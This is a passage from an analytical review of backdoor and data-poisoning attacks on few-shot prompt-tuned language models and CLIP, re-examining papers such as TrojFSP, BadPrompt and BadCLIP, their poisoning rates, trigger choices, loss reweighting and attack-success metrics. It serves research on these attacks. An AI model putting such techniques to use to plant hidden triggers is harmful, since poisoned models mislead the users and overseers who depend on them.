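LWS scores 50.9% on DART with no variation between runs, the same score Zhang and colleagues list for always giving the more common answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the older attacks make the model "prone to imbalances" because they were not designed for few-shot training.

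Label counts can't be the whole explanation, and the trigger and training procedure must matter a lot too. At each point on the curves, the five attacks poisoned the same number of examples, so their label counts should have been about the same. Yet BadPrompt lost only 1.5 points on DART. Even at 10 poisoned examples, random replacement gives 21 examples of the target class to 11 of the other, which roughly doubles the odds of the target class. That would flip uncertain reviews, but it wouldn't make a well-trained model give every review the same label.

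EP's clean accuracy of 51% is also odd because the original attack changes only the vector of one trigger word, so a model should classify any review without that word exactly as before. The adapted version must have changed something else, perhaps because it also trained the prompt or the model on the poisoned set. Some of the damage may therefore come from how Cai and colleagues adapted the older attacks.

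The trade-off also depended on the victim model. With P-tuning, Cai and colleagues found that BadNet's clean accuracy held steady as they added poisoned examples. On TREC, BadNet's best result with P-tuning was 85.0% clean accuracy and 99.6% attack success, about as good as BadPrompt's 84.8% and 99.8%.

Newer attacks in other settings show less of a conflict between attack success and clean accuracy. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a backdoor triggered by input length. On Gemma-3-4B, clean accuracy was 91.7% before poisoning and 91.0% after. Clean accuracy stayed about the same as the poisoning rate rose, while attack success levelled off once the rate reached about 5%, which would be one or two examples in a set of 32 reviews.

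*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a large poisoning rate can reveal an attack, because it shifts the model's overall predictions towards the target class. It therefore tests attacks at a rate of 1%. A few-shot attacker can't go that low, since 1% of 32 reviews is less than one review. But a few-shot user would also have trouble spotting the shift. If the prompt labelled 60% of a balanced test set of 32 reviews negative, that would be about 19 reviews instead of 16, which could easily be chance. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the 16-shot experiment on a frozen model.

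### Giving clean target examples less weight

An attacker could reduce the imbalance by poisoning fewer examples, but Zheng and colleagues found that this weakens the backdoor. When they poisoned only one or two of the 16 positive reviews (*a* = 0.1), attack success on SST-2 was only 35.4%.

Their alternative, Target-Class Shrink, keeps the triggered examples and reduces the weight of the clean examples in the target class. The loss becomes

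$$L = L_{\text{other}} + b\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{trigger}}$$

where *L*_other covers the clean examples of the other classes, *L*_target the clean examples of the target class, and *L*_trigger the triggered examples. The factor *b* lies between 0 and 1. The target label now has a total weight of *mb* + *ma*(*n* − 1). For this to equal *m*, the weight of every other class, the attacker needs

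$$b + a\,(n-1) = 1$$

With two classes and *a* = 0.5, *b* must also be 0.5. The 16 clean negative reviews then count as 8, and the 8 triggered ones bring the total to 16. With five classes, keeping *b* at 0.5 limits *a* to 0.125, or two examples from each of the other four classes. Raising *a* to 0.25 brings *b* to zero, so the clean target examples drop out. When there are many classes, an attacker can therefore poison only a small part of each.

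Zheng and colleagues say they used *a* = *b* = 0.5 as the default in all experiments. On SST-5, those values give the target label a weight of 40 and each other class a weight of 16. Yet they report a clean accuracy of 32.6%, compared with 33.1% without poisoning, and an attack success of 98.3%. Either they used a smaller *a* on SST-5, or a large imbalance did little harm. A prompt that scores 33% on five classes doesn't have much accuracy to lose, so this result is weak evidence about the method.

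The paper's text also describes reducing the number of clean target examples, while the equation reduces their weight. Halving the weight of all 16 reviews keeps some of what the prompt would lose if 8 of them were dropped. If the reviews are a random sample, the weighted sum has the same expected value as the sum over 8 reviews, but its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. With so few examples, an attacker would do better to follow the equation.

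Balancing the totals unbalances the clean examples. With *b* = 0.5, clean positive reviews have a weight of 16 and clean negative ones a weight of 8. The 8 triggered reviews make up the difference if the prompt does not respond to the trigger. A prompt that responds to the trigger treats clean reviews separately, and among those, positive outweighs negative by two to one. The correction therefore overshoots more as the attack becomes more effective.

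Zheng and colleagues varied *a* and *b* together on SST-2. The middle two columns show the resulting weights, and clean positive reviews always have a weight of 16.

| *b* | *a* | Weight of clean negative reviews | Weight of triggered reviews | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | 2 | 14 | 71.6 | 97.1 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 4 | 12 | 74.4 | 97.9 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 77.5 | 99.3 |
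| 5/8 | 3/8 | 10 | 6 | 77.6 | 90.3 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 12 | 4 | 77.8 | 84.9 |

Every row has 16 reviews for each label, yet clean accuracy ranges from 71.6% to 77.8%. It is lowest when the prompt is trained on almost no clean negative reviews and many contradictory ones. Beyond *b* = 1/2, clean accuracy barely changes, but attack success drops by 14 points as the number of triggered reviews falls from 8 to 4. Equal shares are a sensible choice on these figures, although Zheng and colleagues chose them using the same data set they use to judge the method.

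The middle row matches the main result for TrojFSP, so the table apparently shows results for the complete method at different settings. The ablation isolates the effect of reweighting. It starts with an attack that trains all 20 tokens on the imbalanced set.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No poisoning | 78.1 | – |
| Imbalanced poisoned set | 56.5 | 94.1 |
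| With Target-Class Shrink | 68.3 | 81.4 |

Reweighting recovers 11.8 of the 21.6 points lost to poisoning, slightly more than half. Imbalance may not account for all of the recovered points, because lowering the weight of clean negative reviews pushes predictions towards positive, which would offset a bias from contradictory labels just as well as one from label counts. The remaining 9.8 points could come from overfitting, contradictions, or the loss of clean negative evidence. TrojFSP recovers most of them by training a single token and controlling how much attention it receives.

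Attack success probably fell because some of the original 94.1% depended little on the trigger. If every mistake in the first attack was a positive review classified as negative, a clean accuracy of 56.5% on a balanced test set means that the model misclassified 87% of positive reviews without any trigger. If attack success counts only positive reviews, the trigger would then have added 7 percentage points. With reweighting, the same calculation gives 63% without the trigger, so the trigger would have added 18 points. The real error split may be less extreme, but the reweighted backdoor could depend more on its trigger even though its attack success is lower.

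Another option would be to keep the target class's weights unchanged and raise the weight of the clean positive reviews to 1.5. This also balances the totals, at 24 each, and clean positive reviews then outweigh clean negative ones by only 1.5 to 1. Zheng and colleagues don't test this option.

### Triggers that need fewer examples

BadPrompt limits the damage by choosing triggers that the model can learn from very few examples. It starts with words that a clean model already associates with the target class, then discards those that the model represents much like ordinary examples of the other classes. It chooses a suitable trigger for each input from the remaining candidates. Cai and colleagues got their best SST-2 result on DART with only 4 poisoned reviews, half as many as in the 24-to-16 example. If these replace randomly chosen reviews, the training set has about 18 target labels and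 14 others.

The filtering step deals with contradictions instead of counts. If a trigger resembles ordinary negative reviews and the attacker trains the model to answer "positive" when it appears, the model may start to answer "positive" to ordinary negative reviews too. (On SST-2, Cai and colleagues' target class was positive.)

They tested each part of BadPrompt by leaving it out. Averaging the appendix's figures over its five data sets gives:

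| Version | DART, clean accuracy (%) | DART, attack success (%) | P-tuning, clean accuracy (%) | P-tuning, attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering | 81.0 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| Random choice among candidates | 85.2 | 80.8 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Top candidate for every input | 84.3 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 85.8 |
| Complete method | 89.0 | 95.3 | 88.3 | 98.1 |

Filtering raises clean accuracy by seven or eight points and attack success by 10 to 14 points, whereas adding poisoned examples usually improves one at the expense of the other. On SST-2, filtering raises clean accuracy from 87.2% to 92.0% for DART and from 77.9% to 92.2% for P-tuning.

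Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The random-choice results for SST-2 are identical for the two victims, including the standard deviations, so one pair is probably a copying error. A few entries also differ between the main paper and the appendix. For P-tuning on TREC, attack success is 90.4% in one and 99.8% in the other. Also on TREC, using the top candidate for every input gave a clean accuracy of 90.0%, higher than both the complete method's and the 86.3% without poisoning.

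A larger problem is that the triggers may work without any poisoning. Words that already suggest a positive review could make an unpoisoned model classify a negative review as positive. Testing a clean prompt on inputs that contain the triggers would measure this effect. Cai and colleagues don't report an attack success rate for the clean models, so it is unclear how much of the 97.1% success rate comes from training.

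Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran this control in *PPT: Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models via Poisoned Prompt Tuning*, using a rare word as the trigger and RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of RoBERTa-large, as the frozen model. With a clean prompt, the trigger sent 6.5% of SST-2 test inputs and 43.8% of RTE test inputs to the target class. Even a neutral trigger can therefore seem fairly successful when the model is weak at the task.

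### Earlier attacks on a frozen model

Zheng and colleagues reran five earlier attacks with 16 examples per class and RoBERTa-large frozen. Three of them, BToP, Notable and BadPrompt, normally change the model's weights. The other two, PromptAttack and Du and colleagues' Poisoned Prompt Tuning, train only a prompt.

| Attack | SST-2, clean accuracy (%) | SST-2, attack success (%) | SST-5, clean accuracy (%) | SST-5, attack success (%) |
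| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No poisoning | 78.1 | – | 33.1 | – |
| BToP | 68.1 | 85.0 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| Notable | 69.8 | 89.1 | 28.5 | 65.9 |
| BadPrompt | 68.0 | 86.1 | 26.3 | 86.8 |
| Poisoned Prompt Tuning | 70.5 | 90.1 | 27.9 | 92.1 |
| PromptAttack | 72.8 | 50.8 | 30.7 | 52.9 |
| TrojFSP | 77.5 | 99.3 | 32.6 | 98.3 |

Every earlier attack loses at least five points of clean accuracy on SST-2, and the four that reach 85% attack success lose about eight to ten. Results on MR, another set of film reviews, are similar. TrojFSP's clean accuracy on MR is 73.1% in the comparison, but Zheng and colleagues list 75.5% in their main results.

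All five also keep much higher clean accuracy than the plain attack at the start of TrojFSP's ablation, which has 56.5%. That attack was therefore unusually damaging, and improvements over it overstate what TrojFSP adds to earlier work.

BadPrompt's clean accuracy is 24 points lower here than in Cai and colleagues' test with DART. Most of that gap, 15.4 points, is present without poisoning, as the difference between the unpoisoned frozen prompt and unpoisoned DART. The other 8.6 points arise because BadPrompt lowers accuracy more on the frozen model than it does with DART.

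The rerun can't show that freezing the weights alone caused this extra loss, because it also used a different template and prompt method. The comparison also lists no poisoning rates for the rival attacks. BadPrompt uses a clean model to select its triggers, and using a clean model with 78% accuracy may result in worse triggers. A fairer test would freeze the weights in Cai and colleagues' own set-up and change nothing else.

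BToP has a similar problem. According to Cai and colleagues, it first plants its backdoor in the model using 30,000 poisoned sentences, then adapts the model with 16 clean examples per class. It reached 88.9% clean accuracy and 99.9% attack success. When the model must stay clean and frozen, BToP cannot use those poisoned sentences, its main source of data, so its scores of 68.1% and 85.0% in that setting are for a rather different attack.

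Poisoned Prompt Tuning is a better guide to the effect of little data, because the model is frozen in both the full-data and 16-shot tests. Du and colleagues trained on 60,613 SST-2 examples plus triggered copies equal to 10% of the clean set. Clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%, and attack success was 100%. In the 16-shot rerun, the same method lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy and reached 90.1% attack success. The two tests used different sizes of RoBERTa and perhaps different poisoning rates, but freezing the model evidently doesn't by itself cause a large loss of clean accuracy.

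The full data set was also less imbalanced. If its classes were equal in size, adding 6,061 triggered copies would give the target label 1.2 times as many examples as the other label, compared with 1.5 times in the 24-to-16 case. Less imbalance and more data could each explain part of the better result. Training on 24,000 examples of the target label and 16,000 of the other would show which matters more, because it would add data while keeping the ratio at 1.5.

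In a large data set, triggered copies can be too small a share of the examples for the attack to work well. When Du and colleagues cut the poisoning rate to 0.3%, or about 180 triggered copies, attack success with a 20-token prompt on RoBERTa-base was only 21.3%. A few-shot attacker can do far better with 8 copies, because they make up a fifth of the training set. That larger share helps the prompt learn the trigger, but it also skews the labels.

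Even with plenty of data and balanced labels, a backdoor can lower accuracy. Du and colleagues trained one prompt on SST-5 with five backdoors, each with a different target class. If they used equal numbers of triggered copies for each, every label gained the same number of examples. Accuracy fell by half a point with BERT and about two points with RoBERTa-base, but with T5 it fell from 55.1% to 42.0%. T5 also lost 11 points with a single backdoor on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, which has 94,267 training examples. Neither a shortage of examples nor uneven labels can explain the drop on SST-5, and Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more easily disturbed by a poisoned prompt.

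## What overfitting does to clean accuracy and to attack success

Zheng and colleagues claim that overfitting lowers both the clean accuracy and the attack success of a backdoored prompt. On 16-shot SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, they varied how many of the 20 prompt tokens the attacker trains on poisoned data. Their measurements support the claim about clean accuracy much better than the claim about attack success.

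| Poisoned tokens | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.1 | – |
| 1 | 77.5 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 75.2 | 99.2 |
| 12 | 69.9 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 64.3 | 99.2 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 100.0 |

As the prompt grows from 1 to 20 tokens, clean accuracy falls by 13.3 points and attack success doesn't fall. Most of the loss, 10.9 points, comes between 8 and 16 tokens. The table doesn't show the spread across runs, but in the main results the one-token prompt's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs. The difference between one and two tokens therefore means little, but the drop between 8 and 16 is probably real.

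The one-token row matches the paper's main result, so this test apparently used the complete method, which includes an extra loss term that controls how much attention the poisoned tokens receive. The results look different in the ablation without that term.

| Attention term | Poisoned tokens | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 20 | 68.3 | 81.4 |
| No | 1 | 75.1 | 93.5 |
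| Yes | 20 | 64.2 | 100.0 |
| Yes | 1 | 77.5 | 99.3 |

Without the attention term, a prompt with 20 poisoned tokens has lower attack success and lower clean accuracy than a prompt with one, as Zheng and colleagues claim. In the finished attack, which includes the term, only clean accuracy is lower, so their claim does not hold there. If the two tests differ only in the term, adding it to a 20-token attack raises attack success by 18.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points.

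### Fewer examples

Changing the number of examples has nearly the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues trained the complete attack with 8 to 128 examples per class, always poisoning half of the non-target class.

| Examples per class | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy without poisoning (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 99.3 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| 32 | 99.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 |
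| 64 | 99.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |

Clean accuracy is lowest with 8 examples for both the poisoned and unpoisoned prompts, and the backdoor never lowers it by more than 0.7 points. Attack success drops by almost 20 points when the number of examples falls from 16 to 8 and is otherwise flat.

The small number of triggered reviews probably explains much of this drop. Half of 8 is 4, and when Zheng and colleagues used 4 in the 16-shot setting, attack success was 84.9%, not far from 79.8%. With so few triggered reviews, the prompt may learn the particular sentences instead of the structure they share. That would be ordinary overfitting, and it would lower attack success, as the paper says.

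But a smaller training set can also mean fewer training steps, so the prompt may not have learned the trigger well even on the training examples. Zheng and colleagues don't report attack success on the training reviews, which would distinguish the two explanations. A rate near 100% would mean the prompt had overfitted, while a rate near 80% would mean it had failed to fit the training data.

### How attack success can hide failure

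Overfitting can move a prompt partway towards producing the target class for every input. A prompt that always produced the target class would have perfect attack success even though the trigger had no effect.

Suppose the prompt works perfectly on most reviews but fails on a share *ρ* of them. On those, the model ignores both the content and any trigger, and gives the target label with probability *τ*. If attack success counts only reviews from the other class, the two scores on a balanced task are

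$$\text{clean accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \text{attack success} = 1 - \rho\,(1-\tau)$$

Clean accuracy doesn't depend on *τ*, because guessing the target label more often helps one class as much as it hurts the other. Attack success rises with *τ*. With *ρ* = 0.4, clean accuracy is 80%. Attack success is also 80% if the model guesses at random on the failed reviews, but 100% if it always guesses the target label. Dirty-label poisoning mislabels examples as the target class, so the model will tend to guess that class on failed reviews. Under these assumptions, overfitting lowers attack success only to the extent that the model guesses the other label on those reviews.

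The worst-case calculation used earlier for the imbalanced attack gives a minimum for what the trigger contributes to any pair of scores. Let *A* be clean accuracy, *S* the attack success on inputs from the other class, and *q* the share of those inputs that already get the target label without the trigger. The trigger's own effect is *S* − *q*, and on a balanced two-class test *q* is at most 2(1 − *A*). So

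$$S - q \;\ge\; S - 2(1 - A)$$

The table applies this to some SST-2 results. The four attacks on DART, the method that also trains the model's weights, come from Cai and colleagues.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Minimum effect of the trigger (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the target class | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| LWS on DART | 50.9 | 100.0 | 1.8 |
| EP on DART | 51.3 | 100.0 | 2.6 |
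| RIPPLES on DART | 62.8 | 90.5 | 16.1 |
| Frozen model, 20 poisoned tokens | 64.2 | 100.0 | 28.4 |
| Frozen model, 1 poisoned token | 77.5 | 99.3 | 54.3 |
| BadPrompt on DART | 92.0 | 97.1 | 81.1 |

The three systems below the first row that have perfect attack success also have some of the smallest guaranteed effects. These are minimums, so the true effects could be much larger. For the prompt with 20 poisoned tokens, the trigger could account for 28 to 100 points. Clean accuracy for each class would narrow that range, but Zheng and colleagues don't report it for this test.

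On TREC, which has six classes, the clean accuracy of LWS and EP stays near 20%, again about the accuracy of always predicting the same class.

Cai and colleagues also rank attacks by the sum of clean accuracy and attack success, which understates this failure. A classifier that always answers with the target class scores 150 out of 200, and RIPPLES scores only 3.3 points more on SST-2, at 153.3.

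Attack success is also a poor measure of how well a prompt has learned its task. Across five data sets and three models, Zheng and colleagues report attack success of 97.3 to 99.9% but clean accuracy of 32.6 to 88.5%.

### Which inputs count

The definition of attack success can change the score by tens of points. If a paper counts every triggered input that ends up in the target class, the score includes inputs that belong there anyway. Let *π* be their share of the test set, *t* the share of them that the model still labels correctly with the trigger, and *s* the attack success on all other inputs. The reported score is then

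$$S_{\text{all}} = \pi\,t + (1-\pi)\,s$$

With balanced classes and *t* = 100%, this gives:

| Success on other classes (%) | Score, two classes (%) | Score, five classes (%) | Score, ten classes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| 90 | 95 | 92 | 91 |

The choice matters most for weak attacks on tasks with few classes. When Zheng and colleagues reran PromptAttack on SST-2, it scored 50.8%, which could mean that the trigger worked on half of the positive reviews or that it had no effect. Their definition covers all inputs with triggers, which suggests that it had no effect. But they also report 35.4% for an attack with very few poisoned reviews. If they counted both classes, a prompt unaffected by the trigger should have scored about 50%, unless it predicted "positive" more often than "negative". So it remains unclear which inputs they counted.

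Another rule counts only inputs that the system classified correctly before the attacker added the trigger. If inputs that already had the target label keep it, the score becomes

$$s_{\text{correct}} = \frac{s - q}{1 - q}$$

This adjustment removes the successes that need no trigger. A 90% success rate on the other class drops to 83% when *q* is 40%, and to 50% when *q* is 80%. The adjustment does not change the result when *s* is 100%, so it would not reveal any weakness in the prompt with 20 poisoned tokens.

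Cai and colleagues describe a rule of this kind, but one of their results doesn't fit it. The clean accuracy of LWS on DART stays at 50.9%, which suggests that the model gives every review the same label, presumably the target. In that case, the only reviews it classifies correctly before the trigger is added are those in the target class, and the trigger doesn't change their labels. Attack success under the stated rule should then be zero, or undefined if the rule excludes the target class, but they report 100%.

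BadPrompt probably counted every triggered input that ended up in the target class, including those that already belonged there. If so, its reported 97.1% on SST-2 means that the success rate on reviews from the other class, which are the ones that matter to an attacker, could be as low as 94.2%, which is still high.

### Clean features and trigger features

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) propose in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* that a model can overfit in two ways. They studied image classifiers, not soft prompts. In their main tests, a small network already trained on other classes sorts images into five new classes after seeing five examples of each.

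Liu and colleagues tried six existing attacks with different numbers of poisoned images. When there were few, the classifier stayed fairly accurate on clean images but hardly responded to the trigger. As the number increased, attack success rose and clean accuracy fell. They conclude that the classifier overfits clean features when there are few poisoned images and trigger features when there are many.

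As further evidence, Liu and colleagues plotted the network's internal vectors using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. Triggered images lay close to ordinary ones, and those from BadNet, which adds a visible patch, lay closest. A classifier with only 25 images would have trouble finding a boundary between groups that overlap so much. Their own attack, FLBA, uses a trigger that moves images further from their original position, and keeps all labels correct.

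The table compares it with four dirty-label attacks. Baseline++ trains a new classifier on the 25 images. ProtoNet compares each new image directly with those examples, without training on them.

| Attack | Baseline++, clean accuracy (%) | Baseline++, attack success (%) | ProtoNet, clean accuracy (%) | ProtoNet, attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.4 | 19.2 | 69.9 | 17.3 |
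| BadNet | 64.4 | 36.2 | 49.9 | 20.6 |
| Blended | 62.9 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 21.1 |
| Refool | 65.3 | 69.8 | 51.1 | 17.1 |
| WaNet | 46.2 | 59.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| FLBA | 65.5 | 89.1 | 61.6 | 60.1 |

Unpoisoned models have an attack success of 17 to 19%, close to the 20% expected if the score includes images from the target class. If it excluded them, and the unpoisoned Baseline++ model's errors were spread evenly over the classes, the score would be about 7%. So the existing attacks on ProtoNet have essentially no effect beyond the 17 to 19% seen without poisoning.

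Those same attacks still cut ProtoNet's clean accuracy by about 19 to 44 points. ProtoNet does no training on the 25 images, so it can't have memorised them through training. The mislabelled images are poor examples to compare with. Some of the damage that Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting may therefore come directly from wrong labels, and the same may be true in soft prompt tuning.

The feature plot is also only suggestive. BadNet has the lowest attack success of the dirty-label attacks on Baseline++, which fits the plot. But on MAML, a method that trains a network to adapt quickly, BadNet has higher attack success than WaNet (50.4% versus 44.0%). Distances in a t-SNE plot can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues don't compare training and test losses, so their account of overfitting is an interpretation of the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success.

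FLBA shows that the trade-off between clean accuracy and attack success isn't fixed. On Baseline++, it matched Refool's clean accuracy, and its attack success was 19 points higher. Attack success also rose with the number of poisoned images, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder, FLBA reached 95.9% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from a more distinctive trigger and how much from correct labels.

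### Higher clean accuracy after poisoning

Some poisoned models are more accurate on clean inputs than unpoisoned ones. In *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested ProAttack, a clean-label attack that uses the wording of a hand-written prompt as the trigger. They used 16 examples per class on four data sets and 24 on a fifth, and tested BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, XLNet-large and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained all of each model's weights, so this is another test without soft prompts.

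Zhao and colleagues emphasise gains in clean accuracy, such as 14.4 points for GPT-Neo on CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. That gain is for a poisoned model with a prompt over an unpoisoned model without one. Over an unpoisoned model with a prompt, the gain is 2.3 points. On this fairer comparison, poisoning raised clean accuracy in 6 of 20 combinations of model and data set, and lowered it by 2.6 points on average.

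Three of those six gains are on CoLA. Zhao and colleagues tested on its validation set, where about 69% of the sentences are grammatical. The largest gain is XLNet's, from 60.6 to 69.1%, with an attack success of 100%. A model that labeled every sentence grammatical would get the same two scores if "grammatical" was the attack's target class, so on an uneven data set, clean accuracy can rise even if the model has stopped telling the classes apart.

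Some of the other gains may arise because Zhao and colleagues chose the number of poisoned examples that worked best for each combination. RoBERTa-large reached 85.8% on TREC with 8 poisoned questions, compared with 82.6% without poisoning, but only 45.0% with 6 and 66.2% with 10. Because accuracy varies so much with the number of poisoned questions, the 3.2-point gain is weak evidence that poisoning helped.

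The results on SST-2 are closer to the usual trade-off. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Poisoned reviews | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large | GPT-Neo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.1 / – | 87.9 / – | 76.4 / – | 82.9 / – |
| 2 | 88.3 / 12.8 | 85.8 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 94.7 | 76.8 / 52.2 |
| 4 | 81.9 / 41.1 | 87.6 / 84.9 | 66.6 / 100 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| 6 | 84.0 / 84.2 | 80.4 / 87.1 | 56.1 / 100 | 75.6 / 96.2 |
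| 8 | 81.1 / 96.5 | 69.5 / 100 | 54.8 / 100 | 70.2 / 95.9 |
| 10 | 80.4 / 99.6 | 64.5 / 100 | 53.7 / 100 | 76.1 / 99.9 |

BERT-large keeps its clean accuracy with two poisoned reviews, but the trigger mostly fails. With ten, the trigger works every time on RoBERTa-large, which loses 23 points of clean accuracy. This resembles the pattern Liu and colleagues describe, though GPT-Neo's clean accuracy shows no clear trend after the first drop.

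The losses might come from an imbalance in prompt wording. All the poisoned reviews come from the target class, so when 10 are poisoned, only 6 target reviews keep the ordinary wording, compared with 16 from the other class. A model that has learned the trigger could then be biased against the target class on clean reviews. Relabelling can't explain the losses, because every label in these training sets is correct and each class keeps 16 examples throughout.

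XLNet's clean accuracy of 53.7% and attack success of 100% could come from either this failure or a model that always answers with the target class. The trigger controls the answer completely in the first case and does almost nothing in the second.

### Trained and new classes

The clearest case of attack success failing to carry over to unseen classes comes from CLIP. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained backdoored prompts on half the classes of each data set, with 16 images per class, and tested them on both halves. They compared a fixed soft prompt, like CoOp's, with one that a small network adapts to each image, like CoCoOp's. The table gives averages over 11 data sets.

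| Prompt | Trained classes, clean accuracy (%) | Trained classes, attack success (%) | New classes, clean accuracy (%) | New classes, attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, unpoisoned (CoOp) | 82.7 | – | 63.2 | – |
| Fixed, backdoored | 76.2 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 2.2 |
| Adapted to the image, unpoisoned (CoCoOp) | 80.5 | – | 71.7 | – |
| Adapted to the image, backdoored (BadCLIP) | 79.6 | 99.5 | 69.9 | 99.0 |

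On the trained classes, the backdoor in the fixed prompt works well but lowers clean accuracy by 6.5 points. On new classes, it lowers clean accuracy by only half a point, and the attack almost never succeeds. Anyone who measured only clean accuracy on the new classes would see little difference between the backdoored prompt and an ordinary one.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed prompt, which a trigger in the image can't change. Training can still make triggered images match the target class better than the other trained classes, but it never compares those images with the new classes. When the prompt depends on the image, the trigger also changes the text vectors, and the backdoor works with the new classes too.

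A film-review prompt never meets new classes, so its backdoor can't fail in this way.

BadCLIP lowers clean accuracy only slightly on average, but its effect varies widely between data sets. On the new classes of Oxford Pets, its clean accuracy is 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp. On the new classes of FGVC Aircraft, it is 31.8%, compared with 23.7% for CoCoOp. Attack success is above 99% in both cases, so it does not indicate whether clean accuracy fell or rose.

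*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested BadCLIP and three adapted image attacks on image-dependent prompts, using ten data sets in a 16-shot setting. Averaged over the data sets, clean accuracy fell from 80.4% on trained classes to 67.5% on new ones, and attack success fell from 89.4% to 82.0%. The accuracy figures also include unpoisoned models, so they don't isolate the backdoor's effect on accuracy.

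Jindal and colleagues also give averages for each attack, including a version of BadCLIP that they trained to respond only to the exact trigger.

| Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadCLIP | 81.8 | 98.5 |
| BadCLIP, exact trigger only | 81.6 | 64.4 |
| Blended | 81.7 | 99.7 |
| WaNet | 82.1 | 93.0 |
| SIBA | 75.9 | 66.3 |

Making BadCLIP more selective lowered its attack success by 34 points but barely reduced its clean accuracy. The reverse happened when Zheng and colleagues poisoned more tokens. SIBA had both low clean accuracy and low attack success.

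## Training one prompt token and controlling the attention it receives

Reweighting the examples brings TrojFSP's clean accuracy on 16-shot SST-2 to 68.3%, still 9.8 points below an unpoisoned prompt's. Its attack success is 81.4%. Zheng and colleagues raise both scores by training only one of the 20 prompt tokens on the poisoned data and adding a loss term that controls how much attention that token receives.

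### Choosing the token

The attacker starts from a soft prompt that already works on clean reviews and ranks its 20 tokens by the importance score that XPrompt uses for pruning, then retrains only the lowest-scoring token on the joint loss. For RoBERTa-large, this cuts the number of trainable parameters from 20,480 to 1,024. Zheng and colleagues call the method selective token poisoning and reason that a low-scoring token carries little information that the clean task needs, so changing it should do little damage.

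The score doesn't quite measure this. It depends on what happens when a token becomes slightly longer or shorter, whereas retraining can move the token in any direction. If **p** is the token and **g** the gradient of the loss on some example, the score uses **p** · **g**, but moving the token by *δ* changes the loss by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \mathbf{g} \cdot \delta$$

The lowest-scoring token is not necessarily the safest one to retrain. Suppose the token is (2, 1) and its gradient is (−0.3, 0.6) on every example. Then **p** · **g** is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0, the lowest possible score, yet adding 0.5 to the token's second number raises the loss by 0.3. With 32 examples the ranking is also noisy, so another token may have the lowest true score. The backdoor also has to work through the retrained token, so a token that could never influence the model's output would be useless to the attacker.

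Like EP, one of the older attacks that Cai and colleagues adapted, *TrojFM* (2024) trains only the vector of the trigger word, in this case to save memory on models with as many as 70 billion parameters. Ordinary inputs don't contain that word, so the change can't affect them. TrojFSP alters a prompt token, which comes before every input, so the token has to make the model predict the attacker's label on triggered reviews without harming its predictions on clean ones.

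### Fewer numbers or an intact clean prompt?

In the ablation, training one token instead of 20 raises clean accuracy from 68.3% to 75.1% and attack success from 81.4% to 93.5%. That recovers 6.8 of the 9.8 missing points of clean accuracy. The ablation table doesn't show how much the results varied between runs. If they varied about as much as the finished attack's, which had a standard deviation of 2.6 points over five runs, the standard error of the difference would be around 1.6 points. The gain in clean accuracy is about four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

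Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, since one token has far fewer parameters to train. The gain could equally come from leaving the other 19 tokens unchanged. Those tokens make up most of a prompt that scored 78.1% before poisoning, and the attacker may have left most of it undamaged.

Parameter count is not a very strong explanation by itself, because one token already has more than enough trainable parameters to fit all 40 terms of the poisoned loss, at least in the linear approximation used earlier.

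The test with different numbers of poisoned tokens gives mixed evidence for the other explanation. Poisoning the first eight tokens lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points, and poisoning the next eight lowered it by another 10.9. The larger second drop is expected if the attacker started with the lowest-scoring tokens, as the method implies, and those were the less important ones. But the last four tokens should then have been the most important, and poisoning them lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Either the score is a poor guide to which tokens matter for the clean task, or poisoning 16 tokens had already done nearly all the possible damage.

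Some simple controls would help separate the explanations. In the table below, a control succeeds if it matches selective token poisoning on both scores.

| Control | Numbers trained | What success would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One randomly chosen token of the clean prompt | 1,024 | The importance score is unnecessary |
| A new prompt with only one token | 1,024 | A small prompt is enough, even without 19 clean tokens |
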